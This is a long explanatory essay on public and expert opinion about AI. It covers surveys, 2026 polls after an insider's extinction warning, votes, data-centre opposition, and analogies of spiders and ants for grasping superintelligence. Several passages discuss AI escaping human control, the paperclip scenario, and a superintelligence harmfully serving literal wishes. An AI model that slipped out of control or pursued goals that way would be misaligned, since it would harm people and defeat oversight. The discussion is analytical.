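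In O'Donovan and colleagues' study, the researchers' own answers may be the best argument against their view. From a list of possible harms, the researchers and the British public picked the same top three: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. If the public's fears came mainly from ignorance, they would probably differ more from the experts' fears. The two groups disagreed much more about benefits. Outsiders may not know about some of them, or may doubt that the benefits will reach them.

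### Who gains, and who is in charge

People who expect to gain from AI have a reason to like it, whether or not they understand it. Simperl (2026), in *More fear than hope*, gives British figures that help to separate expected gain from understanding. Two-thirds of employers think AI will create more jobs than it eliminates, compared with 28% of the public. Seven in ten employers think it will make jobs easier and more interesting, compared with 35% of workers. Most employers are not AI experts, but their views resemble those of the experts in Pew's survey. When a machine does the work, employers can save money, but their workers may lose their wages. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) found that half of the British public expects AI's economic impact to be worse than a normal recession.

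The American experts also seem to think AI will be better for them than for everyone else. Among them, 76% expected to benefit personally, 20 points more than the share who thought AI would be good for the country. Some of that gap may come from the answer choices, since the question about the country let people choose an equal mix of good and bad, and the question about personal benefit may not have. Still, an expert who expects AI to reduce the number of truck drivers can stay optimistic more easily than a truck driver can.

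Salaries from AI companies explain much less of the 39-point gap between experts and the public. Among experts, 63% of those at private companies and 55% of those at universities were positive about AI's effect on the country, a difference of only 8 points. However, academics' careers also depend on AI, and some academics hope to work for the companies.

Distrust of the people in charge doesn't explain the gap well either, because experts share it. In 2024, 59% of the public and 55% of the experts had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% of the public and 53% of the experts had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it. More than half of each group worried that regulation would not go far enough, and more than half wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives. Among the experts, 60% of academics distrusted companies,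 compared with 39% of those who worked at them, but the academics were nearly as optimistic about AI.

Distrust may still lower outsiders' hopes more than insiders'. An expert who distrusts AI companies can change jobs, advise a regulator or build something better, whereas most people can do little except vote. Eileen Yam of Pew contrasted AI with the early internet in an interview with Wiblin, a podcaster who considers himself an insider. In 1999, when about 40% of Americans used the internet, 62% told Pew that they liked having access to so much information. They had chosen to go online. People today often can't tell when they are dealing with AI, and, as Wiblin pointed out, someone who loses a job to AI can't opt out.

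Self-selection probably matters as much as personal stakes. People who think AI will do a lot of good are more likely to spend their careers on it, and those who change their minds may leave. This would produce a gap in optimism between experts and the public even if experts had nothing to gain and knew no more than anyone else. The optimism of most experts is therefore weaker evidence that AI will be good than it seems. They could still be right, since some of them may have entered the field because they correctly saw what AI could do.

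### Where the public is more hopeful

Americans are more concerned about AI than people in many of the 24 other countries Pew compared them with, according to *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026). In Pew's June 2025 survey of Americans, half of adults were more concerned than excited about AI, and 10% were more excited than concerned.

Hope seems to be more common in poorer countries. Brauner and colleagues describe a survey by Kelley and colleagues, published in 2021, of more than 10,000 people in eight countries. People in richer countries such as the United States, Canada, Australia and France mostly expressed worry or saw AI as futuristic. People in the developing countries, Brazil, India and Nigeria, were more enthusiastic. South Koreans differed from people in the other rich countries by stressing how useful AI could be. The survey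 predates ChatGPT, so people were judging a technology that few of them had knowingly used.

In a separate study, Brauner, Ziefle and colleagues (2024) used the list of 71 statements to compare Germany with China and found the Chinese participants more optimistic about what AI would do for society. The study included only 52 Germans and 60 Chinese, so it is weak evidence about either country as a whole.

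This pattern might arise partly because people in poorer countries have more to gain from AI and less to lose. Where doctors are scarce, an AI that does half of a doctor's job may be a family's only source of medical advice, while in Germany it may look like a cheap replacement for the doctor a family already has. People in poorer countries are also less likely to have the office jobs that chatbots threaten first. People who have seen living standards rise quickly may expect new technology to raise them again.

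But the samples could be misleading. Online surveys in poorer countries tend to reach people who are richer, younger and more urban than the population as a whole, and who may expect to gain from AI. National culture may also matter less than it appears to. Brauner and colleagues cite a large cross-cultural study (Wang, 2025) which found that individual differences shaped people's views of AI more than culture did.

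## The public alarm of 2026

Most surveys of hopes and fears about AI reach people who have never heard an insider say what insiders expect. In 2026 a great many of these people heard it through two posts on the social network X. A February post about jobs drew more than 70 million views, and a September post about extinction drew more than 150 million. Within days of the September post, pollsters were asking Americans whether AI would destroy humanity.

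### Shumer's essay

Matt Shumer, head of the AI company OthersideAI, posted "Something Big Is Happening" on 10 February for the people in his life who don't work in AI. He had been giving them "the polite, cocktail-party version" of his views, because the honest version made him sound as if he had lost his mind. In *Something big is happening in AI*, a shortened version for Fortune, Shumer (2026) compared the moment to February 2020, when a few people were stocking up for a pandemic and everyone else thought they were odd.

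His main evidence came from his own job. He would describe an app in plain English, leave his computer for four hours, and return to find that the AI had written the code, opened the app, clicked through it and fixed the faults. He argued that lawyers, accountants and other office workers would soon have the same experience, and reported that the people building the systems expected this within one to five years. When factories automated, he argued, workers could retrain for office jobs, but AI is improving at every kind of office work at once, so it will also improve at whatever people retrain for.

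The Fortune version mentions neither the Singularity nor superintelligence. Leaving them out is close to what Yudkowsky recommended in 1999 for readers with little tolerance for future shock, and it may have helped the essay spread.

Shumer also offered an explanation for the expectation gap. He said most people had used only free chatbots, which were more than a year behind the paid ones, or had given up after a bad experience in 2023. This probably explains part of the gap, but members of the public on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel read background figures before forecasting and still expected slower progress than the experts did.

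Shumer was less fair to people who had looked at the evidence and disagreed. He wrote that anyone who still thought AI was hitting a wall had not used the current models, was relying on old experience or had an incentive to play AI down. He had an incentive to exaggerate, since he sells AI products and invests in AI companies.

He warned of something "much, much bigger than Covid", but his advice was modest. He told readers to pay $20 a month for a good model, practise for an hour a day, save money, be careful about debt, and impress their colleagues by doing three days of analysis in an hour. This advice makes sense only if people still have employers to impress and savings still buy things. The forecast that reached millions of outsiders therefore included the continuity assumption.

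By the morning of 12 February, X had counted 73 million views of the essay, though QOSHE's *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn't Trying to Scare You* (2026) treated that figure with some caution. Brown, in *AI Industry's Big Flaw*, called the essay a rallying cry for "everyone who doesn't know a Claude from a Codex". The article's headline was a complaint that nobody in the industry "speaks normie".

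Sceptics answered quickly. Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing Shumer got right*, accepted that AI completes complex tasks at record speed, but called Shumer's tone and other conclusions irresponsible. Pavón, in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, objected that nearly all the evidence was personal, and that the comparison with Covid fails because a virus spreads regardless of institutions, whereas AI has to get past regulators, purchasing departments and liability law before it changes anyone's job. Pavón was also sure that Shumer had used AI to write the essay.

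So far Pavón has been right about jobs and Shumer about the technology. AI's abilities grew even faster after February, but US unemployment was still only 4.2% in November, according to *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies* (2026), an Associated Press story on Boston 25 News. But nine months of steady employment cannot refute a forecast of one to five years. If institutions merely delay the effect on jobs, Shumer may have been wrong only about the speed.

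### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. Huamani (2026) reports that he thought neither Anthropic nor its competitors were acting responsibly. In a post on X quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that senior people soften this for the press but express their fear in private.

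People still working at Anthropic then publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought the company was making an honest effort but admitted it had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic safety researcher, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction.

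Coxon and Hubinger made different claims that are easy to confuse. Coxon described what other people thought might happen by about 2030, and gave no probability. Hubinger gave his own probability for the period up to 2036. Neither claimed that extinction was likely, and experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 2%.

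Many outsiders suspect that talk of extinction is a way to make AI products sound powerful. Coxon had an unusually good answer, telling Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". His sacrifice is good evidence that he was sincere, but much weaker evidence that he was right, since people also make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs.

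The computer scientist Cal Newport was less surprised by Coxon's claims than by the replies from Hubinger and Marks. Former employees had made such claims before, and he remembered one in 2023 who was certain that OpenAI was months away from runaway self-improvement. Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon left the public anxious without telling anyone what to do. Shumer, by contrast, had given readers a list of things to do.

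### Why this warning spread

Other insiders had said much the same thing to far smaller audiences. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compared Coxon's post with two earlier resignations. Jan Leike's announcement on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's warning that "the world is in peril", made when he left Anthropic in February 2026, drew about one million. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including co-founders of Anthropic, had signed an open letter asking the US government to support ways of "deliberately pacing" AI development.

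Lichtenberg thinks the audience had changed more than the argument. In February and March 2026, American opinion turned against data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. Before then, about a third of people supported them, a third opposed them and a third had no firm view. By September, polls found that at least 71% opposed having one in their own area, which made data centres less popular than nuclear plants. People who already disliked the industry had a reason to share bad news about it.

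Lichtenberg's other explanation is less flattering. The scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call it an "availability cascade" when a belief comes to seem more plausible just because people keep hearing it. In a related process, an information cascade, people can each behave sensibly and still learn almost nothing from one another.

Suppose a warning is as likely to be sound as not, and each person who judges it is right two times in three. Two people independently judge it sound and share it. A third privately doubts it, but each judgement doubles the odds in one direction, so two endorsements and one doubt leave the odds at 2 to 1 in favour, and she shares it too. The fourth person knows she would have shared it whatever she thought, so her post tells him nothing new and he faces the same choice she did. A million people could share the warning this way, and their posts would provide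 no more evidence than the first two.

Cascades can spread true warnings as well as false ones. Coxon's 150 million views therefore don't make his claim more credible than Sharma's. The agreement of Hubinger and Marks is better evidence, because they know things about Anthropic that ordinary X users don't. But they work together and talk to the same people, so their judgements aren't independent either.

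### Calls to slow down and the president's reply

Politicians responded within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent on the left, worked on a bill to halt the development of superintelligence. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* describes a meeting in Washington the following week where Sanders appeared alongside Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. The two men agree on very little, but both took seriously ideas that a magazine editor could dismiss twenty years earlier as a wish to escape death.

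Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote a blog post in favour of a slowdown, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk also said it was time to pace development. These company leaders had a reason to prefer a slowdown that applied to everyone, because a company that slows down alone may lose its lead.

Trump refused, saying that America should lead the race. The Associated Press reported that he was concerned a slowdown would give China an advantage. By the end of the month, he and about twenty technology executives had agreed on voluntary safety measures, including independent evaluation of their models, but not on binding rules.

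Boston 25 News reports that by the midterm elections in November, Trump had also renamed AI "super intelligence" in federal documents. The government's term includes systems that people already have on their phones. When pollsters ask about superintelligence, even more respondents may think of ordinary chatbots.

### What the autumn polls asked

Five national polls came out between mid-September and early October. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports one by the research firm Public First for Politico, and The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports one by Ipsos for Reuters. YouGov conducted another for CBS News, which reported it in *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). The other two are Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) by AP-NORC, a research centre that the Associated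 Press runs with the pollster NORC.

| Poll | Date (2026) | Sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September | 2,064 US adults | How great is the risk that AI will destroy humanity? | Almost certain 17%, significant 20%, moderate 26% |
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September | 2,064 US adults | Pause AI development to reduce the risks, or continue? | Pause 48%, continue 31% |
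| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September | 2,051 US adults | What should happen to AI development? | Slow it down; very few would stop it completely |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 17–20 September | 1,277 US adults | Would slowing AI development be good or bad? | Good 55%, bad 13% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released 30 September | US adults | How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival? | Very 38%, somewhat 35% |
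| AP-NORC | September, released 8 October | US adults | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or about right? | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slowly 8% |

Politico summarized its poll by writing that 63% of Americans say AI could destroy humanity one day. That figure combines the 26% who chose "moderate" risk with the only 37% who chose "significant" or "almost certain". Hubinger might well call his own estimate of just over 10% moderate, so some of the 26% may think that humanity will probably be fine.

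Asked which concerned them more, 52% of Americans polled by Quinnipiac University chose people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. Almost three-quarters had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

People on both the left and the right shared the fear, as did people in several countries. In Politico's poll, 17% of voters on each side thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, although support for a pause was higher on the left (58%) than on the right (44%). Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, a Romanian report on the same pollster's work in six countries, shows that support for a pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain, with the United States, Canada, France and Spain in between. In every country, more than half of adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.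 All six countries are rich and Western, so the greater optimism that some surveys have found in India or Nigeria may have lasted through the autumn.

Support for stopping AI depends heavily on what "stop" means. CBS News found that very few people wanted to stop it completely. When the Quinnipiac University Poll offered a stop to powerful AI systems "until their safety can be evaluated", 30% chose it and 47% preferred to slow down. El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Arabic report on the same poll, adds that 14% would keep the current pace and 5% would speed up.

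Rivalry with China further complicates the answers. Most people in the CBS News poll thought the United States needed to develop AI faster than China, but when Reuters and Ipsos made people choose, 73% put safe development first and only 23% put staying ahead first. Many Americans apparently want to develop AI more slowly and still stay ahead of China, so politicians can cite public support for either goal.

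### How much opinion moved

The polls with earlier figures suggest that people were nearly as worried before Coxon resigned, so the events of September may explain little of the public's fear.

Reuters and Ipsos have asked since March whether AI is having a negative effect on society. In September 39% said yes, the highest share so far, up from 36% in August. That rise could easily be chance, because each poll has a margin of error of about 3 points, which makes the margin for the difference between two polls √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 points.

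Other comparisons show no rise. In March, HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds* reported that 55% of Americans in a Quinnipiac poll expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. In February, 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026).

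| Question | Before the alarm | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Is AI having a negative effect on society? (Reuters/Ipsos) | 36% in August | 39% |
| Will AI do more harm than good in your daily life? (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 55% in March | 53% |
| Is AI advancing too fast? (Pew Research Center, then AP-NORC) | 63% in February | 64% |

The figures for speed come from different pollsters, and Pew Research Center let people answer "not sure", which 16% did. Excluding those respondents would raise the February figure to 75%. In early May, YouGov (2026) found that 71% thought AI was moving too fast. These figures show no sign of a jump in September, though differences in wording could hide a small change in either direction.

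Opinion had moved more over the previous year, with the share in Quinnipiac's polls who expected AI to do more harm than good rising from 44% in 2025 to 55% in March 2026. In the March release, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a slight majority also said that AI was developing faster than they had expected. Many outsiders had therefore noticed, before Coxon wrote, that their expectations were too low.

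Fear of extinction is older still. Gizmodo reported that in May 2023, six months after ChatGPT appeared, 61% of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos poll thought AI could threaten civilisation. The Hill's *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity* (2023) reports a Quinnipiac poll from the same month in which 54% thought AI would threaten humanity and 31% thought it would help.

Support for slowing AI down was also there from the start. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reports a 2023 YouGov poll of 1,001 people in which 72% wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up. In another poll that September, which Vox also covered, 63% of 1,118 respondents thought regulation should aim to prevent superintelligence. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank, commissioned both. Its director told Vox that the way technologists set the direction of society is "extremely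 undemocratic", so a reader might reasonably suspect that the questions were worded with a bias. But pollsters with no such cause to promote have since found majorities for caution as well.

Politicians and company leaders changed much more in September than the public did. They began to say publicly what most Americans had been telling pollsters for three years.

### What such answers mean

Long-standing answers can still be confused ones. In October 2025 Yahoo and YouGov asked 1,770 American adults how likely various statements about AI were. Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* (2025) lists the shares who thought each one somewhat or very likely:

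- AI will improve but never surpass human intelligence: 61%
- AI will be able to do any intellectual task a human can: 64%
- AI will become so intellectually advanced that humans can't control it: 63%
- AI will destroy humanity: 53%

Out of every 100 people, 61 thought AI would never surpass human intelligence and 63 thought it would become too advanced to control. Those figures add up to 124, so at least 24 people must have said both. If the two answers were unrelated, about 38 would have said both (61% of 63).

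The two statements don't strictly contradict each other. People can lose control of things that are less intelligent than they are, such as a forest fire or a computer virus. Someone might also call both outcomes "somewhat likely" and mean that each has a 40% chance. But according to the statement about control, AI will escape because it is so *intellectually* advanced, which is hard to reconcile with the belief that it will never be cleverer than people.

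In a survey from the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5% agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7% agreed that it would have valuable ones. At least 21% must have agreed with both statements. That overlap alone doesn't prove they were confused, since both statements are probably true.

Part of the overlap in the Yahoo poll may come from agreement bias, the tendency of some people to say yes to whatever a pollster asks. They may want to be polite or finish quickly, or each statement may sound reasonable by itself. Suppose that 24 of every 100 respondents called everything likely. The other 76 could then consist of 37 who thought AI would never surpass people and 39 who thought it would escape control, with nobody who thought both. Only 29 of those 76, or 38%, would have said that AI will destroy humanity,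 compared with the 53% that made the headlines.

This is only an illustration, since nobody knows how many people answered that way. Pollsters can reduce the problem by asking people to choose between alternatives, and most people still favour caution when asked this way. The Quinnipiac University Poll offered four options on the pace of AI, and 77% chose to stop or slow down. Agreement bias is therefore a stronger objection to the figures on extinction than to those on slowing down.

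Many people also form an opinion on AI and extinction only when someone asks, because they have never needed one before. They put it together from whatever comes to mind, such as a film, a headline or a worry about work. In the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, explained his thinking to the Associated Press: "There was a movie called 'Terminator,' where the robots came back and killed everybody." His chief concern was that self-driving trucks would take his job.

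Answers formed this way depend on what people have just heard. Most of the September polls took place within two weeks of Coxon's post, and 69% of the people in the Reuters/Ipsos poll had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. The question itself can also give people information that affects their answers. YouGov describes how one pollster in 2023 told people that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter citing "profound risks to society and humanity", and then asked whether they supported a pause. Respondents who had no opinion therefore heard an argument for a pause just before they answered.

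Small differences between polls can change the results a great deal. In October 2025, 53% of American adults thought AI was likely to destroy humanity. In a poll the following June, only 27% of registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Nothing happened in between that would have halved the fear, but the samples differed, and so did the other questions in each poll. Any single figure for the share of Americans who expect AI to kill everyone therefore depends on the questionnaire used.

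People can worry about extinction without expecting it, just as a parent can be very concerned about a 1% risk. YouGov found in 2023 that 62% of adults under 30 were concerned about the end of the human race, compared with 29% of those over 64, but the two groups differed less about how likely it was. Quinnipiac's figure of 73% measures concern, so it could be accurate even if hardly anyone expects AI to wipe people out.

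The alarm therefore doesn't show that outsiders have adopted the insiders' view of the future. Most people in the Yahoo poll feared that AI would escape control, but most also doubted that it would ever surpass them. Coxon's fear depends on superintelligence, but many of the people who shared his post may have feared a powerful but rather stupid machine, or the companies that own it.

### Whether fear changed votes

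*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken around the start of June. Most of those who thought AI was likely to cause human extinction did not name it as one of their top two political issues. While 27% of all voters thought extinction from AI was likely, only 6% named AI in their top two. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two. That leaves about 2% who thought extinction likely and named AI, or roughly one in thirteen of those who expected extinction.

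"Don't care" is too harsh, because the poll question gave no date and a person who expects extinction in 200 years can sensibly worry about rent first. Jain thinks the danger remains theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives, and that opinion could then move fast, as it did after the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion. Jerusalem Demsas, who edits the magazine that commissioned the poll, said that "the formation of public opinion on AI is literally happening in real time".

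Some people also feel powerless. Theusch said about AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". If he is right, he has little reason to make it a priority, however much it frightens him.

The September alarm did not turn AI into a leading election issue. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), published in October, 44% of registered voters said AI was very important to their vote. AI ranked eleventh of sixteen issues, just behind gun policy and far behind the economy, at 84%. Democratic voters were more likely than Republican voters to call AI very important, by 54% to 34%.

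Voters in the November election gave similar answers. The AP Voter Poll surveyed more than 100,000 of them in the two weeks or so up to 3 November. According to Boston 25 News, about six in ten thought AI would do more to hurt society than to help it, but about a quarter called it a "crucial" factor in their vote, compared with about half for high prices and slightly more than half for government corruption. The AI figure can't be compared with the 6% in June to show a trend, because voters in the AP poll could call as many issues crucial as they liked.

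Voters who did care about AI also had trouble knowing whom to reward. About four in ten Americans trusted neither party on the issue, the Los Angeles Times reports, and only about half of each party's supporters thought their own side was better at handling it. Two-thirds disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, and his party lost badly, but most voters also blamed his policies for inflation. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, was frustrated by Trump's opposition to regulation and doubted that the Democrats would do better.

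### What people did

Fear has not stopped people from using AI. While the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good rose from 44% to 55% in Quinnipiac's polls, the share who used it for research rose from 37% to more than half, according to HotHardware. Only 27% had never used AI. Stewart regularly uses it to create assignments and tests, but she is deeply concerned about what it does to children.

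Using AI while worrying about it isn't necessarily inconsistent. One teacher who gives up AI loses an evening to marking and does nothing to make superintelligence less likely. Drivers who worry about climate change are in the same position. Use of AI is therefore a poor test of whether people mean what they tell pollsters. Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old Republican in New Mexico, was more relaxed. She thinks AI is wonderful for some purposes but expects it to make people lazy and less connected to one another. She told the Associated Press that "the speed doesn't really bother me".

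People have acted mostly on data centres, where they had some power to get their way. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion, according to figures Lichtenberg cites. Over the summer, two governors who had earlier welcomed the industry, Republican Greg Abbott of Texas and Democrat Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, moved to pause or restrict construction. Pew Research Center found that 61% of voters dislike leaders who support data centres nearby, and 8% like them.

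Most of the campaigning against data centres began months before Coxon's post, and the complaints are about noise, water and electricity bills. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 77% of respondents worried that their electricity would cost more. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn't Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* treats fear of extinction and hostility to data centres as separate kinds of opposition to the same industry. The campaigning could slow AI down whatever its motives, but residents who defeat a data centre have usually protected their own neighbourhood, and the company can look for another site.

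## Comparing humans to insects and spiders

People's questions about the future of AI are mostly about things that already matter to them. Kevin Kelly, a former editor of the technology magazine Wired, wrote in 2017 that people at his talks most often asked whether machines would become so much smarter than us that they would take all our jobs and resources, and humans would go extinct. The polls of 2026 found similar worries about work and survival.

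Questions about who will have jobs and money are sensible, but they may miss most of what will matter. People might understand a world shaped by superintelligence as poorly as a spider understands music. The spider can feel the notes, but it responds to them as something to eat or escape. Similarly, people might look at a very strange future and see only what present life has taught them to look for.

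### What a spider makes of a tuning fork

In 1880 the physicist C. V. Boys reported in the journal *Nature* that he had brought a tuning fork sounding the A above middle C (440 Hz) to the webs of garden spiders. The spiders turned to face the fork and approached it as they would a trapped insect, according to Davies and Hesselberg (2022) in *The Use of Tuning Forks for Studying Behavioural Responses*.

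Davies and Hesselberg then tried two tuning forks on 78 wild autumn spiders in south-east Wales. The spiders almost always attacked the 440 Hz fork but mostly fled from the 256 Hz one, which is close to middle C. They probably took the higher note for prey and the lower one for a threat, because small prey such as mosquitoes beat their wings 500 to 650 times a second, while bees and wasps, which can be dangerous, beat theirs 100 to 250 times.

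Spiders are very sensitive to vibration. They feel it through tiny slits in the outer skeleton of their legs, and *Effect of spider's weight on signal transmittance in vertical orb webs* reports that the smallest movement these slits can detect is between 1.4 and 30 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). Spiders can also learn to tell notes apart. Davies and Hesselberg mention an experiment in which Bays trained garden spiders to associate two notes about an octave apart with different prey. But a vibration can mean only a few things to a spider. According to *Unpicking the signal thread of the sector web spider Zygiella x-notata*, it may come from a possible mate, a rival, prey or a predator.

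Spiders also investigate. Hung, Corver and Gordus (2026), in *Dynamic vibration-driven feedback shapes predator–prey interactions in an orb-weaving spider*, filmed spiders and fruit flies together on webs at up to 1,000 frames a second. The spiders turned towards whichever thread was vibrating most. When a fly's vibrations weakened, the spider often crouched or shook the web and then kept still, and the signal from the fly became stronger. This is a good way to find a fly, but doing it better only makes the spider better at finding flies. Many of the Welsh spiders stopped or dropped off the web before they reached the tuning fork. A spider may discover that the fork isn't food, but nothing in this behaviour would lead it to the idea of a tune.

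### The argument step by step

1. A spider responds to vibration as a sign of the few things that matter in its life, such as prey, predators and mates.
2. Music reaches the spider as vibration, so the spider treats it as a sign of one of those things or ignores it.
3. Melody and harmony are not among those things, and the spider cannot notice that it is missing them.
4. People think about the future with concepts that come from present life, such as jobs, money and social rank.
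5. A world shaped by superintelligence would differ from present life in important ways for which people have no concepts.
6. People's questions about that world will therefore miss much of what is important in it, and people will not notice.

The biology supports the argument's assumption about spiders. People may also respond most readily to familiar dangers. The forum post *Can someone, anyone, make superintelligence a more concrete concept?* observes that people who talk about losing their jobs to AI sound sad or angry, as one would expect, while people who talk about extinction often sound as if they were discussing a technical detail. It compares superintelligence to household gas, which people can't smell until someone adds a scent.

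The argument depends almost entirely on the claim that the future will contain important things for which people have no concepts. The spider comparison illustrates this claim but isn't evidence for it, because a spider's inability to understand music has no bearing on whether superintelligence is coming or what it would do.

History gives more direct support. The forum post *the future will be weirder than that* compresses each century since the sixteenth into a year. In the fourth year, which begins in 1820, railways appear in January, the telegraph in March, the idea that people may be descended from monkeys in May, and the telephone in July. A forecaster in 1820 who asked only about the price of horses would have missed nearly all of this. But unlike spiders, which never come to understand a tune, the people who lived through these changes learned what a telephone was.

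### Vinge's animals and the opaque wall

The best-known analogy similar to the spider one is Vernor Vinge's comparison of people with animals. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he argued that most animals can solve new problems only about as fast as natural selection does. People can try out possibilities in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that machines running these simulations at much higher speeds would make the future as different from the human past as people are from the lower animals.

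Vinge did not think speed alone would make a mind incomprehensible. He asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of dog life, and clearly expected that it would not. By the same reasoning, a human mind run very fast would still think human thoughts. Vinge called a sped-up human mind "weak superhumanity". The comparison of humans to animals concerns "strong superhumanity", a mind that differs from ours in more than speed. He admitted that it was hard to say what such a mind would be like.

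He thought science fiction writers had run into an "opaque wall", which was an early sign of this difficulty. They could once set their most fantastic futures millions of years away. Galactic empires might once have seemed beyond anything humans would run, but now even empires of a few planets seemed beyond them.

The wall is weaker evidence than it looks, because a novelist needs characters whose troubles readers can share. A future might be useless for fiction long before it became impossible to predict. For example, an economist who expects machines to do all the work can say something about wages in that world, even if they couldn't write a good story set there.

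Vinge often stated the claim in its strongest form. He told Wired in 1995 that things are "completely unknowable" beyond the Singularity (quoted in a collection of predictions at Elon University). In a 2008 interview included in Orban's *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he said that a goldfish could not understand the conversation he and the interviewer were having. The blog Wait But Why (2015) told a popular audience that there is no way to know what a superintelligence will do, and that anyone who pretends otherwise doesn't understand the idea.

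Taken literally, the comparison implies that nobody can know anything about the consequences of superintelligence, so it would be pointless to worry about it or look forward to it. Hardly anyone who works on AI safety could accept this, because it would also mean that nobody can know whether careful engineering makes a good outcome more likely than careless engineering does.

The blog post *We need a better word than "Singularity"* makes a comparison closer to the spider and the music. Our ancestors before language could not have grasped the beauty of poetry, however long someone explained it. They would have lacked a whole kind of pleasure as well as some facts. *Eutopia is Scary* makes a milder claim, because a visitor to Yudkowsky's better future could at least describe the customs that would offend them.

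### Ants in charge of people

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer uses ants to ask what would happen if the weaker mind gave the orders. He assumes that people have solved the technical problem of making a superintelligence follow their wishes, and asks whether they would like the result. He cannot directly describe an option that no human could have thought of, so he writes seven short memoirs by people who serve ants, because human readers can see the ants' blind spots.

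In one memoir, the people feel deep satisfaction whenever they kill an anteater that threatens a colony. They therefore breed anteaters on enormous farms, drop them beside the ant hills and spear them. Sometimes an anteater eats many ants before the people spear it. The ants could not have foreseen this, and nobody can explain it to them afterwards, because they cannot understand what a farm is.

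Conitzer contrasts this with a familiar story about an AI that values only paperclips and makes them out of everything it can reach. People who hear that story can see what went wrong, but he suspects that with a real superintelligence they might never find out.

Rules that prevent anteater farms also prevent much of the help people could give ants. In several of the memoirs, a fungus is killing the ants. If people may only pass on information, they can tell the ants where food and predators are, but they can't explain infection. If they may only do things that ants would recognise, they can lead infected ants away from the colony, but they can't use an antifungal drug.

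In the last memoir, which allows far more freedom, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences debates what ants would want if they understood everything people understand. It decides they would want to travel at close to the speed of light so they could watch other colonies develop quickly. Conitzer doubts that the question has an answer, because ants that could understand such things would be different creatures.

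The spider and the ants both misunderstand what they hear, but the ants also get what they asked for, in terms they chose. People who ask about jobs and money may one day give a superintelligence instructions in the same terms. If it were told to keep everyone in work, it might break things so that people could mend them. Humans can imagine that mistake, but the ants' example suggests that the real ones could be harder to recognise.

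Conitzer admits that the comparison is strained, since ants did not create people and AI is not a product of biological evolution. He also suspects that many researchers who discuss superintelligence have a more modest machine in mind, such as one that might understand every subject about as well as a very talented person could understand a single subject after a lifetime of study. People could still usefully take part in decisions with such a machine if they had enough help.

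### What insects get right about people

Hal Finney (1998) gave what is still the best reply to the insect comparison, in a message to a mailing list for people interested in radical technology. He pointed out that insects may not understand anything. A butterfly finds flowers without understanding them. If insects understand nothing, their failure to understand people doesn't show how well a creature that does understand things would cope with a greater mind.

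He proposed a fairer test, which is to treat an insect's instincts as a model of the world and check whether they predict people in as much detail as they predict anything else. They often do. Butterflies avoid large animals, and they are right to avoid people too, since some of the people who come near them want to catch them. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches don't know what a city is, but they have lived alongside humans for a very long time.

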